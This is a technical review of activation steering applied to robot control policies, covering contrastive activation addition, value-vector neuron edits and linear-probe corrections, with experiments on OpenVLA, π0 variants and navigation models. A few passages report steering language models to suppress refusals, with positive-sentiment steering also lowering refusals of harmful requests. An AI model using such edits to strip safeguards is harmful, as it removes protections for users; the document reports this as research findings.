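# Activation steering of robot policies at inference time: what carries over from language models and what does not

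## Activation steering and learned robot policies

Activation steering changes a trained neural network's behavior by editing its activations, the numbers it computes as it runs, without changing its weights. Researchers developed the technique mainly on language models, where it can make a chatbot refuse more often or agree less readily, and on image generators. Since 2025 they have also tried it on learned robot policies, neural networks that map camera images and other sensor readings to motor commands. Most of these policies learn by imitating recorded demonstrations.

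A robot may do its task correctly but move too fast for the person standing next to it, or lift a full cup higher than its owner likes. Retraining for each such preference requires demonstrations and computing time, whereas steering is meant to let someone adjust the robot's behavior while it works. Whether steering is useful depends on assumptions borrowed from language models, and it is far from obvious that all of them hold for robots.

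### Editing a network while it runs

Most of these networks are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are pieces of text or small patches of an image, and turns each token into a long vector of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. At each position, a layer computes an update from the vectors at that position and others, then adds it to the existing vector. This running sum is called the residual stream. An activation is the vector at one layer and one position for a particular input. Llama 2 7B, an open language model from Meta used in much of the steering literature, has 32 layers and keeps 4,096 numbers at each position.

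Every later layer reads from the residual stream, so anything added to it affects all the computation downstream. The basic edit is

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the activation the network computed, v is a fixed direction called the steering vector, and α is a number that sets the strength of the steering. A negative α steers in the opposite direction, and α = 0 leaves the network unchanged.

Everything then hangs on the choice of v. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, gave the recipe from which much later work starts, usually shortened to CAA. It needs pairs of inputs that match except that one shows the behaviour and the other shows its opposite. The network processes both, and the experimenter records the activation for each at a chosen layer. The steering vector is the average difference:

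v = (1/N) Σ [h(behaviour present) − h(behaviour absent)]

with the sum running over the N pairs. Suppose activations had three numbers instead of thousands, and there were three pairs:

| Pair | Behaviour present | Behaviour absent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1, 0) | (1, 2, 1) | (1, −1, −1) |
| 2 | (4, 1, 1) | (0, 3, 1) | (4, −2, 0) |
| 3 | (3, 1, 2) | (2, 1, 1) | (1, 0, 1) |
| Mean | (3, 1, 1) | (1, 2, 1) | (2, −1, 0) |

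The steering vector is v = (2, −1, 0). For a new input, the network computes h = (1, 3, 2). With α = 0.5, the edited activation is (1, 3, 2) + 0.5 × (2, −1, 0) = (2, 2.5, 2). With α = −1, it is (−1, 4, 2). The third number does not change because the two sets had the same average there. With α = 10, the result is (21, −7, 2), which is far outside the range of 0 to 4 that the recorded activations covered. The later layers would be processing activations unlike any they processed in training, so there is little reason to expect sensible output.

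In the real experiments, each pair was a multiple-choice question written out twice, with only the answer letter at the end changed. One letter stood for the behaviour and the other for its opposite. Panickssery and colleagues used hundreds of pairs per behaviour, took the activations at the answer letter, and added the vector at every position after the user's prompt during generation. Making a vector took less than five minutes on one graphics processor because it needs only forward passes and no training.

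### The assumption that concepts are directions

CAA makes sense only if the network represents a concept as a direction in activation space, an idea known as the linear representation hypothesis. Something like this is plausible because neural networks consist largely of matrix multiplications, which handle directions easily. The normalisation steps inside a transformer also rescale activations, which favours storing information in direction instead of length.

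In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) distinguishes two versions of the linear representation hypothesis. The weak version holds that networks encode some features approximately as directions, and the strong version holds that they encode all or nearly all features this way. He judges the strong version almost certainly false for transformer language models. Experiments on recurrent networks, for instance, have found "onion-like" axes, where moving further from the centre changes the category represented instead of increasing the strength of a single feature.

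Steering also requires more than the existence of a direction. The direction must stay the same across contexts, and moving further along it must produce more of the behaviour, at least within some range. It must also be roughly perpendicular to the directions of other concepts, or steering along one will change the others too. For example, Braun cites earlier work in which steering a model towards positive sentiment also made it refuse fewer harmful requests. A linear probe, meaning a linear function trained to predict a concept from activations, can succeed when none of these conditions holds. Its success shows that the information is present, but not whether the later layers use it.

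### How reliable steering is in language models

On average, CAA works. In the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, Panickssery and colleagues measured the probability the model gave to the answer showing corrigibility, a willingness to accept correction and change. It was 0.57 without steering, 0.83 with the vector added and 0.45 with it subtracted. Steering hardly changed scores on a broad test of general knowledge. Both GPT-4 and human readers judged the model's text to be worse at larger multipliers, so the researchers limited the steering strength. Even within those limits, the results were uneven. For sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, adding the vector should have raised the probability of the sycophantic answer but slightly lowered it, from 0.63 to 0.60.

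Average steering effects also conceal differences between prompts. Braun built CAA vectors for 36 behaviours in the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, using 250 pairs to build each vector and 500 new prompts to test it. For each prompt, he checked whether steering raised or lowered the model's preference for the intended answer. Some prompts were "anti-steerable", meaning that steering lowered this preference. The number of these prompts varied greatly between behaviours.

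He also found two warning signs that an experimenter can check for before steering. The first is low agreement among the individual differences. In the toy table above, the three differences have cosine similarities of about 0.77, 1.00 and 0.63 with their mean, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Behaviours with high agreement had larger effects and fewer anti-steerable prompts. The second sign is overlap between the two sets of activations along the steering vector. Braun takes both results to mean that a single added vector is too simple for behaviours that the network represents in a curved or scattered way. He also made vectors from seven styles of prompt. For the same behaviour, these vectors pointed in clearly different directions but steered about equally well, which makes it hard to speak of "the" direction for a concept.

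Steering can need very little data when the behaviour is a choice among a few discrete options. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) applies it to models that call external software tools. To switch the model from one tool to a second, the procedure averages activations over two or three example requests per tool, subtracts the first tool's average from the second's, and adds the difference once, at the last token of the prompt. The choice of layer matters because an edit at the final layer changes only the scores for the first output token, so it cannot redirect a call between two tools whose names both begin with "get".

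*Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026) reports the finding closest to the robot case. Pinto took vectors made in ordinary single-turn chat, including some that suppressed refusals, and used them in an agent, a loop in which the model calls tools, receives the results and continues. Across a wide range of strengths, the vectors still worked in the agent, and the largest fitted effects were nearly the same as in chat. The strength needed to produce half the effect shifted, but not in a consistent direction. Llama 3.1 8B needed more in the agent than in chat (5.9 against 4.8 in its own units), while Gemma 3 12B needed 62% of its chat strength. Of the six model-and-behaviour combinations that passed Pinto's checks, one shifted up, four shifted down and one showed no clear change. The single upward shift is no longer statistically clear under a stricter rule about which strengths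 to include, so the safer reading is that the shift depends on the model and nobody can yet predict it. Pinto registered a forecast for Gemma in advance, and it had the wrong sign.

His data also show that testing at only one strength can mislead. For Llama, the ratio of the agent effect to the chat effect ranged from 0.07 to 1.11 depending on the steering strength, so someone who tested a single strength could conclude either that agents resist steering or that they do not.

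### An early experiment on a maze-solving agent

Researchers steered a maze-solving agent before they applied the method to robots. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network with 3.5 million parameters. Another group had trained it by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for reaching a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always near the top-right corner of the maze. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the corner.

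They built a "cheese vector" from two forward passes, subtracting the activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with it. They then tested it in 100 mazes, at the square where the routes to the cheese and to the top-right corner diverge. Subtracting the vector made moves towards the cheese much less likely, but adding it had no effect. Adding a "top-right vector" drew the agent to the corner, while subtracting it did nothing. Each vector therefore worked with only one sign, although one might expect from the equation h′ = h + αv that reversing the sign of α would reverse the effect.

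The same authors found eleven channels in the network that tracked the cheese's location. Changing just one of the layer's 32,768 activations, in one of these channels, to 5.5 often sent the agent to the part of the maze corresponding to that activation's position. Moving the real cheese redirected the agent more strongly than any of their edits did. They took this as a sign that they had not found all the parts of the network that make the agent seek cheese.

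This is an encouraging but modest precedent for robotics. The agent had only five possible actions (four moves and standing still), and a computer can generate as many mazes as anyone needs. The experimenters also mainly measured action probabilities, which they could read directly from the network.

### Three kinds of robot policy

Most of the robot policies that people have tried to steer are vision-language-action models, or VLAs. Developers build a VLA by taking a vision-language model, already trained on large collections of images and text, and training it further on robot demonstrations. The pretrained part is called the backbone. According to the overview in *OpenEAI-Platform* (2026), most backbones have 2 to 4 billion parameters, and the full range is 500 million to 7 billion. VLAs differ in how they use the backbone to produce movements.

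**Action tokens.** OpenVLA (2024) takes one camera image and an instruction such as "put eggplant into pot". It outputs seven numbers: a small change in the position and orientation of the robot's hand, and a command for the gripper. To let a language model produce these numbers with as little alteration as possible, the developers divided the usual range of each number into 256 equal bins and replaced the 256 least used tokens in the model's vocabulary with the bins. If movements along one axis mostly lay between −2 and +2 centimetres, each bin would be about 0.16 millimetres wide. The model generates an action autoregressively, one token after another, as it would a sentence. It produces about six actions a second on a high-end consumer graphics card.

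OpenVLA's language model is Llama 2 7B. Its residual stream has the same number of layers and the same width as the one Panickssery and colleagues steered, so methods from language models apply to it almost without change. Some models derived from OpenVLA generate their output differently. The version in *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), for example, replaces the final layer with a small network that outputs continuous numbers directly.

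π0-FAST, from the company Physical Intelligence, keeps the tokens but changes what they stand for. Its tokenizer, introduced in *FAST* (2025), takes a whole stretch of future movement, rewrites it as a sum of slow and fast oscillations with a cosine transform, and compresses the result into tokens. This suits robots that need many commands a second, though generating the tokens one by one remains slow. It also complicates steering, because changing one such token can alter the shape of the entire stretch, where in OpenVLA it would alter one number in one action.

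**A backbone with an action expert.** *π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) joins a 3-billion-parameter backbone to a second, smaller transformer of 300 million parameters, called the action expert. The model takes two or three camera images, an instruction and the robot's current joint angles, and outputs an action chunk, a sequence of 50 future actions predicted in one call. Newer models with the same general design include π0.5 from the same company, Hugging Face's small SmolVLA and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5.

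The action expert produces the chunk by flow matching. It begins with random noise in place of the 50 actions and refines it in ten steps:

A(τ + δ) = A(τ) + δ · u(A(τ), o)

A is the current chunk, and o stands for the images, instruction and joint angles. The progress variable τ runs from 0 to 1 in steps of δ = 0.1. The learned function u gives the velocity that moves noise towards a plausible action. For example, if a single number starts at −0.2 and should end at 0.8, the ideal velocity is 1.0, so each step adds 0.1 and the number reaches 0.8 after ten steps. In practice, the network recomputes the velocity at every step from the unfinished chunk, and a different draw of noise can lead to a different but equally valid movement.

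This design leaves two places to intervene, the backbone and the action expert. The backbone can process the images and instruction once per call and reuse the result, while the action expert runs again at each of the ten steps. An activation in the expert therefore depends on the refinement step as well as the layer and position. The backbone also connects to the expert differently from how an ordinary language model connects to its output. Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, point out that in a token-based VLA the action depends only on the backbone's final layer, whereas each layer of an action expert can draw on the matching layer of the backbone. Much of the expert may therefore be unable to use an edit made late in the backbone.

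**Diffusion policies**, the third family, have no language model. *Diffusion Policy* (2023) introduced the approach and tested it on 15 manipulation tasks, where it beat the best earlier methods by 46.9% on average. The inputs are visual features and the robot's pose. In the procedure that *Score and Distribution Matching Policy* (2024) describes, the network starts from a random action sequence, predicts the noise in it, removes part of that noise, adds a little fresh randomness and repeats. This is similar enough to flow matching that some steering methods suit both. A diffusion policy usually learns one task or a few, with no instruction to follow and no pretrained knowledge of words like "fast" or "gently", so an experimenter has to find steering directions from the robot's behaviour alone.

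### Chunks, closed loops and test settings

All these policies run in a closed loop, in which the robot acts, the scene changes, and the policy computes its next output from the new scene. With action chunks, the policy observes the scene less often. *Crossway Diffusion* (2023) describes diffusion policies as executing one sequence of actions before generating the next from a new observation. Developers choose how much of a chunk to use before calling the policy again. In the *DiMaS* experiments (Khayatan, Meziane and colleagues, 2026), π0.5 produced ten actions at a time, while SmolVLA predicted a new chunk at every timestep. Between calls, the robot carries out actions the policy has already computed, so editing the network cannot change them.

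Two test settings recur, LIBERO and DROID. LIBERO is a simulated environment in which a robot arm handles household objects. It has four suites of ten tasks each, and each task has 50 starting arrangements of the objects. The Object, Spatial and Goal suites consist of shorter tasks, and LIBERO-10 consists of longer ones. DROID is a large collection of demonstrations on real robot arms in many different places, and the name also refers to the standard hardware it was recorded on. DROID is harder to learn from than LIBERO. OpenVLA's developers included it in their training mixture, found that the model's accuracy on it stayed low, and dropped it for the last third of training.

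### Where robots differ from text

A language model ends each step by choosing a word from a list, and a small change to its activations often leaves that choice the same. An action expert outputs continuous values, so a small change can alter every number in the action chunk, and it can enter the calculation again at each refinement step. This might make steering smoother, since a movement's speed can change by small amounts. It might equally make steering more fragile, because a grasp that closes a centimetre to the left of the handle fails, while a sentence with one odd word can usually still be understood.

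When steering changes a robot's action, it also changes the next camera image and every activation that follows. A vector made from ordinary rollouts (complete attempts at a task) soon has to work in situations that the steering itself caused. Buurmeijer and colleagues say that compounding errors are a difficulty language models do not share. Pinto's agents suggest that the difference is one of degree, since a text model that receives tool results is also in a feedback loop, and the right steering strength had already shifted in that setting. In physical loops, some actions also cannot be undone, so correcting the next activation is too late once the gripper has closed on the wrong object.

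Robot data are scarce and narrow. When *OpenVLA* appeared, the largest manipulation datasets held between 100,000 and a million examples, while its pretrained parts had probably been trained on trillions of tokens. Its developers went through their robot data 27 times, where one or two passes are normal for a language model. Black and colleagues gathered about 10,000 hours of demonstrations for π0, but these covered only seven robot configurations and 68 tasks. A policy trained on such data may never have formed a general notion of, say, moving carefully, in which case there is no direction to find. Contrast sets are also harder to build for robots. Panickssery and colleagues could write two prompts that differed in a single letter, but a slow and a fast recording of the same task differ in the path of the arm and in every image, as well as in speed. A mean difference will include all of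 these.

Only rollouts can show whether a steered robot still does its job. For a language model, a single forward pass gives the probability of an answer letter, and Panickssery and colleagues needed just 50 questions to measure an effect. Testing a robot policy on one LIBERO suite takes 500 simulated attempts for each combination of layer and steering strength, and on hardware someone has to put the objects back after every attempt. If a policy's true success rate is 80%, the rate measured over only 50 rollouts can be off by about 11 percentage points in either direction by chance. That is enough to hide a serious loss of skill or make one appear where there is none.

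## Steering through the policy's language model

A VLA outputs motor commands, but its backbone was trained on text before it was trained to control a robot. If the neurons it used for "slow" or "up" survive robot training and still affect the output, someone could slow a robot down by activating its "slow" neurons, without collecting demonstrations or fitting a vector. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) tried this on OpenVLA in simulation and on π0-FAST with a physical arm in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*. Other groups have since repeated the method on other policies, with much less consistent results.

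### Reading a neuron as a list of words

A transformer layer has two parts. Attention moves information between token positions. The feed-forward layer then works on each position separately, using thousands of neurons. For an input x, neuron i computes one number, fᵢ(x), which measures how active it is. The output of the feed-forward layer is

FFN(x) = Σᵢ fᵢ(x) wᵢ

The vector wᵢ is the neuron's value vector, the fixed vector it adds to the residual stream when active. The input changes only how much of each value vector goes into the sum. OpenVLA has about 352,000 value vectors, or roughly 11,000 per layer.

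A language model chooses its next token by multiplying the last residual stream vector by an output matrix, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. A neuron's value vector has the same length as the residual stream, so multiplying it by the same matrix gives the tokens that the neuron would promote if it wrote straight to the output. When those tokens are "up", "Up" and "UP", the neuron gets the label "up". This method requires only the network's weights. Häon and colleagues chose it over sparse autoencoders, which find features by training on large sets of recorded activations, because robot data are scarce.

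The researchers first checked whether value vectors still had recognizable token patterns after robot training. They randomly chose ten value vectors from each layer of π0 and of the vision-language model it was built on, and counted a vector as having a pattern if at least four of its top 30 tokens belonged together. Some vectors had a clear pattern, such as tokens related to computer mice and keyboards, while others had a spelling pattern or none. Patterns were about as common after robot training as before it.

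Action tokens had also spread into every layer, though they were most common in the last. One OpenVLA vector had "up" as its top token and an action token second. This pairing doesn't establish a link between the word and the movement, because OpenVLA reuses its action tokens for every output number. A token that means a certain vertical movement in one position means a rotation or a gripper command in another.

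To steer, one picks a set S of neurons with the wanted label and overwrites their activity with a constant α:

f̃ᵢ(x) = α if i is in S, and fᵢ(x) otherwise

The residual stream therefore shifts by

Δ = Σ (α − fᵢ(x)) wᵢ, summed over the neurons in S

The size of the edit depends on how active the neurons already were, unlike in CAA. Suppose a "slow" neuron has the value vector (0.2, −0.1, 0) and an activity of 0.5. Overwriting the activity with α = 10 adds 9.5 times the value vector, or (1.9, −0.95, 0). If the neuron's activity on a later image is 4, the same α adds only 6 times the value vector, or (1.2, −0.6, 0).

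Häon and colleagues chose some sets of neurons by hand, searching each neuron's top tokens for keywords. They chose others automatically, by representing each neuron as a weighted average of the embeddings of its top five tokens, grouping neurons with similar averages, and taking the group nearest to the embedding of a word such as "up".

### The first experiments

In simulation, Häon and colleagues ran OpenVLA on the ten tasks of LIBERO-10, with ten rollouts per task for each setting. They hand-picked clusters of 10 or 20 neurons for "fast" and for "slow" and tried six values of α from 2 to 20. On average, the fast clusters displaced the robot's hand 27.73% more than the slow ones, and 148.54% more in the most extreme setting. All ten matched comparisons were statistically significant, but the effect sizes ranged from slightly below zero (−0.091) to very large (1.419).

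These figures compare the fast and slow clusters with each other but not with the unsteered robot, so they cannot show which cluster caused the difference. Häon and colleagues also give no success rates for the simulation. This is a serious gap because a hand also travels farther when it overshoots a mug and has to come back.

They then tested how the edit's effect depends on its location in the network, using "up" clusters drawn from the first half of the layers, the second half, or all of them. The mean displacement along the y axis was 0.007 for the early clusters, 0.086 for the late ones and 0.098 for clusters from the whole network. Two explanations seem plausible, and the experiment does not distinguish between them. Late neurons sit closer to the output matrix, so their labels may be more accurate. An early edit also has to pass through many more layers that can transform or cancel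 it.

The hardware tests used a UR5, an industrial robot arm. π0-FAST had not been trained on this setup and could not do the tasks on it, so Häon and colleagues fine-tuned the policy on their own demonstrations. In one task, the arm puts a toy penguin in a basket, and they recorded 25 demonstrations each with a low, medium and high lift. In the other, it puts a toy seal on a plate, and they recorded 120 demonstrations at three speeds. The instructions never mentioned height or speed. The policy had therefore already been trained on low and slow versions of the test tasks, and steering only had to elicit them.

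For each concept, they overwrote six neurons with α = 10. They found the "slow" neurons by searching for "slow" and "safe", and the "fast" neurons by searching for "fast" and "risk". They compared steering against no edit, against overwriting six randomly chosen neurons, and against adding words to the instruction, as in "low place penguin in basket". Each condition had ten rollouts.

The "low" neurons gave the lowest lifts, and the "slow" neurons gave the smallest movements per step. The "high" and "fast" neurons gave results similar to the unsteered baseline, so steering this robot worked in only one direction, much like the vectors in the maze-solving agent. Häon and colleagues suggest that the policy may already represent its ordinary movement as high and fast. Random neurons changed little, which is the study's best evidence that the word labels matter.

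Adding words to the instruction also had less effect than steering. The comparison put prompting at a disadvantage, though, because the instruction had stayed the same during fine-tuning regardless of height or speed, so the policy was not trained to connect a word like "low" with the height of its lift.

In the speed test, Häon and colleagues computed the action for every condition at each step but executed only the unsteered one, so that they could compare all conditions on the same images. The test shows that steering the "slow" neurons shrinks the next commanded movement in situations that an unsteered robot gets into. It cannot show whether a robot that executed the steered actions would keep moving slowly or finish the task. The height test was the only hardware test in which the robot executed the steered actions.

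### Later tests of the same method

Buurmeijer and colleagues compared value vectors on π0.5 with their own method, which fits linear readouts to labelled data. They measured how the robot grasped objects, which objects it chose and how high it lifted them. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned π0.5 to move the arm of a Mobile ALOHA robot towards red or yellow chips on a table. They then tried to control which colour it approached using six "red" or six "yellow" neurons, giving it only the instruction "Approach the chips."

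In *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Babu, Kotevska and colleagues (2026) also studied OpenVLA, measuring height and speed on all four LIBERO suites. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models in Simulation*, a student project at UC Berkeley by Roychowdhury, Pagdanganan and colleagues, steered OpenVLA with a "fast" cluster at layer 13. In *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on*, Makowski, Gode and colleagues (2026) tested DualVLN, a policy that follows spoken-style directions through buildings. They set the neurons for one direction word to 10 and those for the opposing word to −10.

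| Test | Policy and number of rollouts | Intended change | Unsteered | Value vectors | Prompt instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buurmeijer and colleagues | π0.5, simulation, 100 | Grasp wine bottle at its base | 28% | 3% | 40% |
| | π0.5, real arm, 50 | Grasp mug by its handle | 14% | 38% | 46% |
| | π0.5, real arm, 50 | Choose banana over metal fork | 52% | 64% | 40% |
| | π0.5, real arm, 50 | Choose glass bowl over plastic | 48% | 94% | 62% |
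| | π0.5, simulation, 100 | Lift by at most 10 cm | – | about 74% | little effect |
| | π0.5, simulation, 100 | Lift by at least 20 cm | – | 0% | little effect |
| Jin and colleagues | π0.5, Mobile ALOHA, 10 per condition | Approach chips of one colour | – | overlaps random vectors | clearer effect |
| Babu and colleagues | OpenVLA, LIBERO, α = 20 | Higher hand | 71.37% success | 27.37% success | – |
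| | OpenVLA, LIBERO, α = 20 | Faster hand | 71.37% success | 1.8% success | – |
| Roychowdhury and colleagues | OpenVLA, LIBERO-Spatial | Faster hand | 3 of 3 succeed | 1 of 108 succeeds | – |
| Makowski and colleagues | DualVLN, 5 episodes | More "forward", less turning | – | forward +3.2%, left −19.3%, right −0.8% | – |
| | DualVLN, 5 episodes | More "left", less "right" | – | left +7.8%, right −3.0% | – |

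With the same policy, value vectors led the robot to the right bowl in 94% of rollouts and to the wrong end of the wine bottle in 97%. The gain on the mug is too large to be chance, but the gain on the banana (12 percentage points over 50 rollouts) could well be chance. Prompting did better than value vectors on both grasps and worse on both object choices.

The coloured chips count against one explanation for this, which is that "glass" and "banana" name things the camera can see, whereas no single word captures the geometry of where to hold a bottle. Red and yellow are as easy to see and name as anything in these experiments, yet steering with them had no clearer an effect than steering with random vectors. With only ten rollouts per condition, Jin and colleagues could have missed a moderate effect, but one as large as the bowl result would have been hard to miss.

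The lifting results agree better with the original study. Steering with value vectors kept the lift under 10 centimetres in about 74% of rollouts but never raised it above 20. The unmodified policy would rarely have stayed under 10 centimetres by chance. Even when Buurmeijer and colleagues drew up to 100 candidate action chunks from it at each step and picked the most suitable, it met either limit in fewer than 10% of rollouts. Two groups, using different robots and different versions of π0, therefore found that steering towards "low" works and steering towards "high" does not. This may reflect what the demonstrations contained, or a disturbed policy may simply lift less. The results from random neurons on the UR5 are some evidence against the second explanation.

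Babu and colleagues tested the method at several strengths, with discouraging results. With α at 5 or 10, the "higher" edit changed the hand's average height by no more than two centimetres in every LIBERO suite. At 20, the hand was lower on average than without steering in all four suites. For speed, α = 10 already cut average success to about 58%, and the hand moved more slowly than normal in three of the four suites.

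Babu and colleagues describe a trade-off in which strong steering produces the intended behaviour but reduces task success. The average hand heights in LIBERO show little sign of the intended effect. They reasonably object that a mean is insensitive because the hand has to come down to grasp things, and they prefer to add up the time and height spent above a threshold. That measure rose in two suites at α = 20, but it also grows when a failed attempt drags on, and most attempts at that strength failed. The trade-off is more convincing in a second set of simulated tasks, based on the BridgeData V2 dataset, where the same strength raised the average speed from 16.9 to 25.2 centimetres per second and cut success from 40% to 14.9%.

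They also give a theoretical reason why speed should be difficult to steer. Unlike height, speed depends on change over time, and OpenVLA computes each action from the current image alone. They argue that no single forward pass can therefore compute speed, so a neuron that correlates with speed need not control it.

This argument seems too strong. OpenVLA outputs a change in the hand's position, and at a fixed number of actions per second the size of that change is the commanded speed, so a single forward pass determines it. The policy has no record of how fast the arm has been moving, so it cannot detect and correct a drift from the desired speed. That is a good reason to add feedback, but it does not show that a fixed edit must fail.

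These results may understate what the method can do. Buurmeijer, Babu and their colleagues were comparing it with their own methods and had little reason to spend weeks improving it. Jin and colleagues kept the original coefficient of 10 for a different policy, although Pinto had found with language-model agents that the right strength can differ even between two uses of one model. The student project had only three unsteered rollouts for comparison. Careful tuning might well make the method work in some of these cases, but it would require rollouts for every new concept, and the main attraction of value vectors was that they needed none.

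### Steering a robot's written reasoning

Steering worked much more cleanly on a verbal behaviour in the same navigation study. AwareVLN, another policy that Makowski and colleagues examined, sometimes writes out its reasoning before choosing an action and sometimes outputs the action directly. It reasoned in 12% of calls with its normal camera, but in only 3% with a fisheye camera mounted lower to match the robot they planned to use.

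To bring the reasoning back, they used what is essentially CAA instead of value vectors. Their vector is the mean difference between activations before written reasoning and before a direct action, and they added it at one layer for the first output token. They tested it on 306 decision points seen through the fisheye camera:

| Steering strength | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, mean vector | 20% | 55% | 90% | 100% |
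| Reasoning, random vector | 3.0% | 2.7% | 2.6% | 1.6% |

Few results in robot steering are this orderly. The frequency rises with each increase in steering strength, and random vectors have no effect. The task also resembles those where steering works best in language models, such as switching between two software tools. The first token determines whether AwareVLN reasons or acts, both options are part of its normal output, and the experimenter can read the result without waiting for a rollout to end.

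In more than 40 real-world trials across eight scenes, Makowski and colleagues also tested whether extra reasoning helps a robot reach its destination. Each trial began with the unmodified policy. If it committed to a wrong choice without correcting itself, or got stuck in a loop, a human operator switched on steering at a strength of 3. The unmodified policy succeeded in 37.2% of trials, and the success rate with steering was 74.4%. These percentages are consistent with 43 trials, in which the robot succeeded unaided in 16, recovered after the operator stepped in in another 16, and failed in 11.

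The doubling is less impressive than it sounds, because steering was used only after a failure. The second figure therefore includes every success of the unmodified policy and could not have been lower than the first. The trials also had no condition in which the operator intervened with a random vector or let the policy run for longer, so some of the 16 recoveries might have happened anyway. The trials do show that a vector computed in simulation with an ordinary camera can be useful on a real robot with a fisheye lens, but they relied on a person to recognise the failure and press the button.

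### When a word is a usable handle on movement

In AwareVLN, steering changes the words the model writes, and those words become part of the input it uses to choose an action. Steering with value vectors skips this step and depends on the assumption that a neuron which promotes the word "slow" will also promote slow movement, even though the network never outputs the word.

The label for a value vector is uncertain. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods for language models, cautions that projecting onto the vocabulary may be less accurate for components inside a layer, such as the feed-forward part, than for the residual stream as a whole. OpenVLA and π0-FAST choose their action tokens with the same output matrix that turns a value vector into the list of words used to label it. But π0.5, as Jin and colleagues ran it, discards the backbone's final output,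 so this matrix plays no part in producing the movement.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Mechanistic Interpretability of Vision-Language-Action Models* treats this as a general problem. Language-model tools assume, among other things, a single residual stream and a single output matrix, and many VLAs lack one or both. The tools still produce plausible numbers for these policies, but the numbers no longer mean what they did in a language model. In the experiments, value vectors produced their best result, the glass bowl, on π0.5 and some of their worst on OpenVLA, whereas this account predicts better results on OpenVLA. A shared output matrix is evidently neither necessary nor sufficient for control.

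The policy's existing behavior seems to matter more. The unsteered π0.5 picked the glass bowl about half the time, so a fairly small push could settle the choice. The UR5 policy had learned low and slow transport from its demonstrations. Steering with a word label is most likely to work in cases like these, where the robot already has several ways of doing the task and the word distinguishes between them. It can still fail, as it did with the chips and the wine bottle. There is little evidence that a label can produce a movement the policy never makes or set a speed precisely.

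Anyone who wants to use value vectors should therefore try the plain instruction first, since it takes no extra work and did better on both grasps. They should then check that steering the selected neurons works better than steering randomly chosen ones, in rollouts the robot actually executes and at a strength that doesn't lower the success rate. No experiment on arm movement has yet reported all of these comparisons. Running them would also produce rollouts that show how the robot moved, and a direction fitted to those movements wouldn't have to rely on the meaning of a word.

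## Linear readouts and the smallest sufficient correction

An experimenter can record how a robot behaves, fit a linear function that predicts the behaviour from the policy's activations, and edit the activations until the prediction is acceptable, without relying on the meaning of a word. Buurmeijer and colleagues steer VLAs this way, and their tests with wine bottles, mugs and bowls compared this method with value vectors. Unlike value vectors, it needs labelled data, but it lets the user set a limit in physical units, such as a lift of at most 10 centimetres. With CAA and value vectors, the user can only tune the steering strength.

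### Observability and controllability

The method borrows two terms from control theory. A system is observable if its internal state can be inferred from its measurements, and controllable if its inputs can drive it to any state. Buurmeijer and colleagues apply both terms to features, meaning any measurable attributes of the robot's behaviour, such as the size of a movement or which object it picks up. A feature's value can come directly from the recorded trajectory or from a person who watches the rollout and labels it.

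Let τ be the trajectory, ξ(τ) the value of the feature, and x a summary of the activations at one layer. The feature is observable at that layer if a single function f gives f(x) = ξ(τ) for every input in a chosen collection. It is controllable to a target set C if a single function g, applied to the activations at that layer, always leads to a trajectory whose feature value lies in C. The function must be the same for every input because trial and error might find a different edit for each rollout, and those edits would not tell us how to steer a new one.

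Neither property holds exactly in practice. The experiments therefore measure how accurately a fitted f recovers the feature and how often g reaches the target. Timing also matters, because early in a rollout the activations may not yet show which grasp the robot will use, and once the robot has chosen, later edits cannot undo the choice.

Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) object in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* that this notion of controllability checks only whether an edited feature propagates through the activations, not whether the behaviour changes. The latest version of the criticised paper avoids this objection by defining controllability in terms of the trajectory the robot actually follows. The objection still applies to any test that measures only activations.

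### Computing the correction

At each layer, the policy holds one vector for each of its N tokens. Buurmeijer and colleagues average these into one pooled activation x and fit a linear probe:

ξ̂ = w · x + b

Here ξ̂ is the predicted value, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. They choose w and b to minimise squared error for continuous quantities such as height, and a classification loss for yes-or-no features such as whether the gripper is open. Averaging discards information about which token held what, but they assume, as language-model researchers often do, that most of the relevant information survives.

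During a rollout, the user specifies an interval from ξ_min to ξ_max. The method then finds the smallest shift u that brings the prediction into the interval:

- if ξ̂ > ξ_max, then u = (ξ_max − ξ̂) w / ‖w‖²
- if ξ̂ < ξ_min, then u = (ξ_min − ξ̂) w / ‖w‖²
- otherwise, u = 0

‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. A shift u changes the prediction by w · u, so any part of u perpendicular to w has no effect. The shortest shift that brings the prediction into the interval is therefore parallel to w and moves the prediction only as far as the nearer end.

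Suppose activations had only two numbers and a probe for lift height in metres had w = (0.3, 0.4) and b = 0. For the activation x = (0.4, 0.3), it predicts 0.12 + 0.12 = 0.24 metres. The user wants at most 0.10, so the prediction has to fall by 0.14. Since ‖w‖² = 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25,

u = (−0.14 / 0.25) × (0.3, 0.4) = (−0.168, −0.224)

The edited activation is (0.232, 0.076), and the probe's prediction is now 0.0696 + 0.0304 = 0.10 metres. The shift from the original activation has a length of 0.28. Reaching the same prediction by changing only the first number would take a shift of 0.47, and changing only the second would take 0.35.

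A fixed steering vector shifts every prediction by the same amount. Adding this u to every activation would change a predicted lift of 12 centimetres to −2 centimetres. The smallest sufficient correction would lower that prediction by only 2 centimetres, to the cap, and would leave a prediction of 8 centimetres unchanged.

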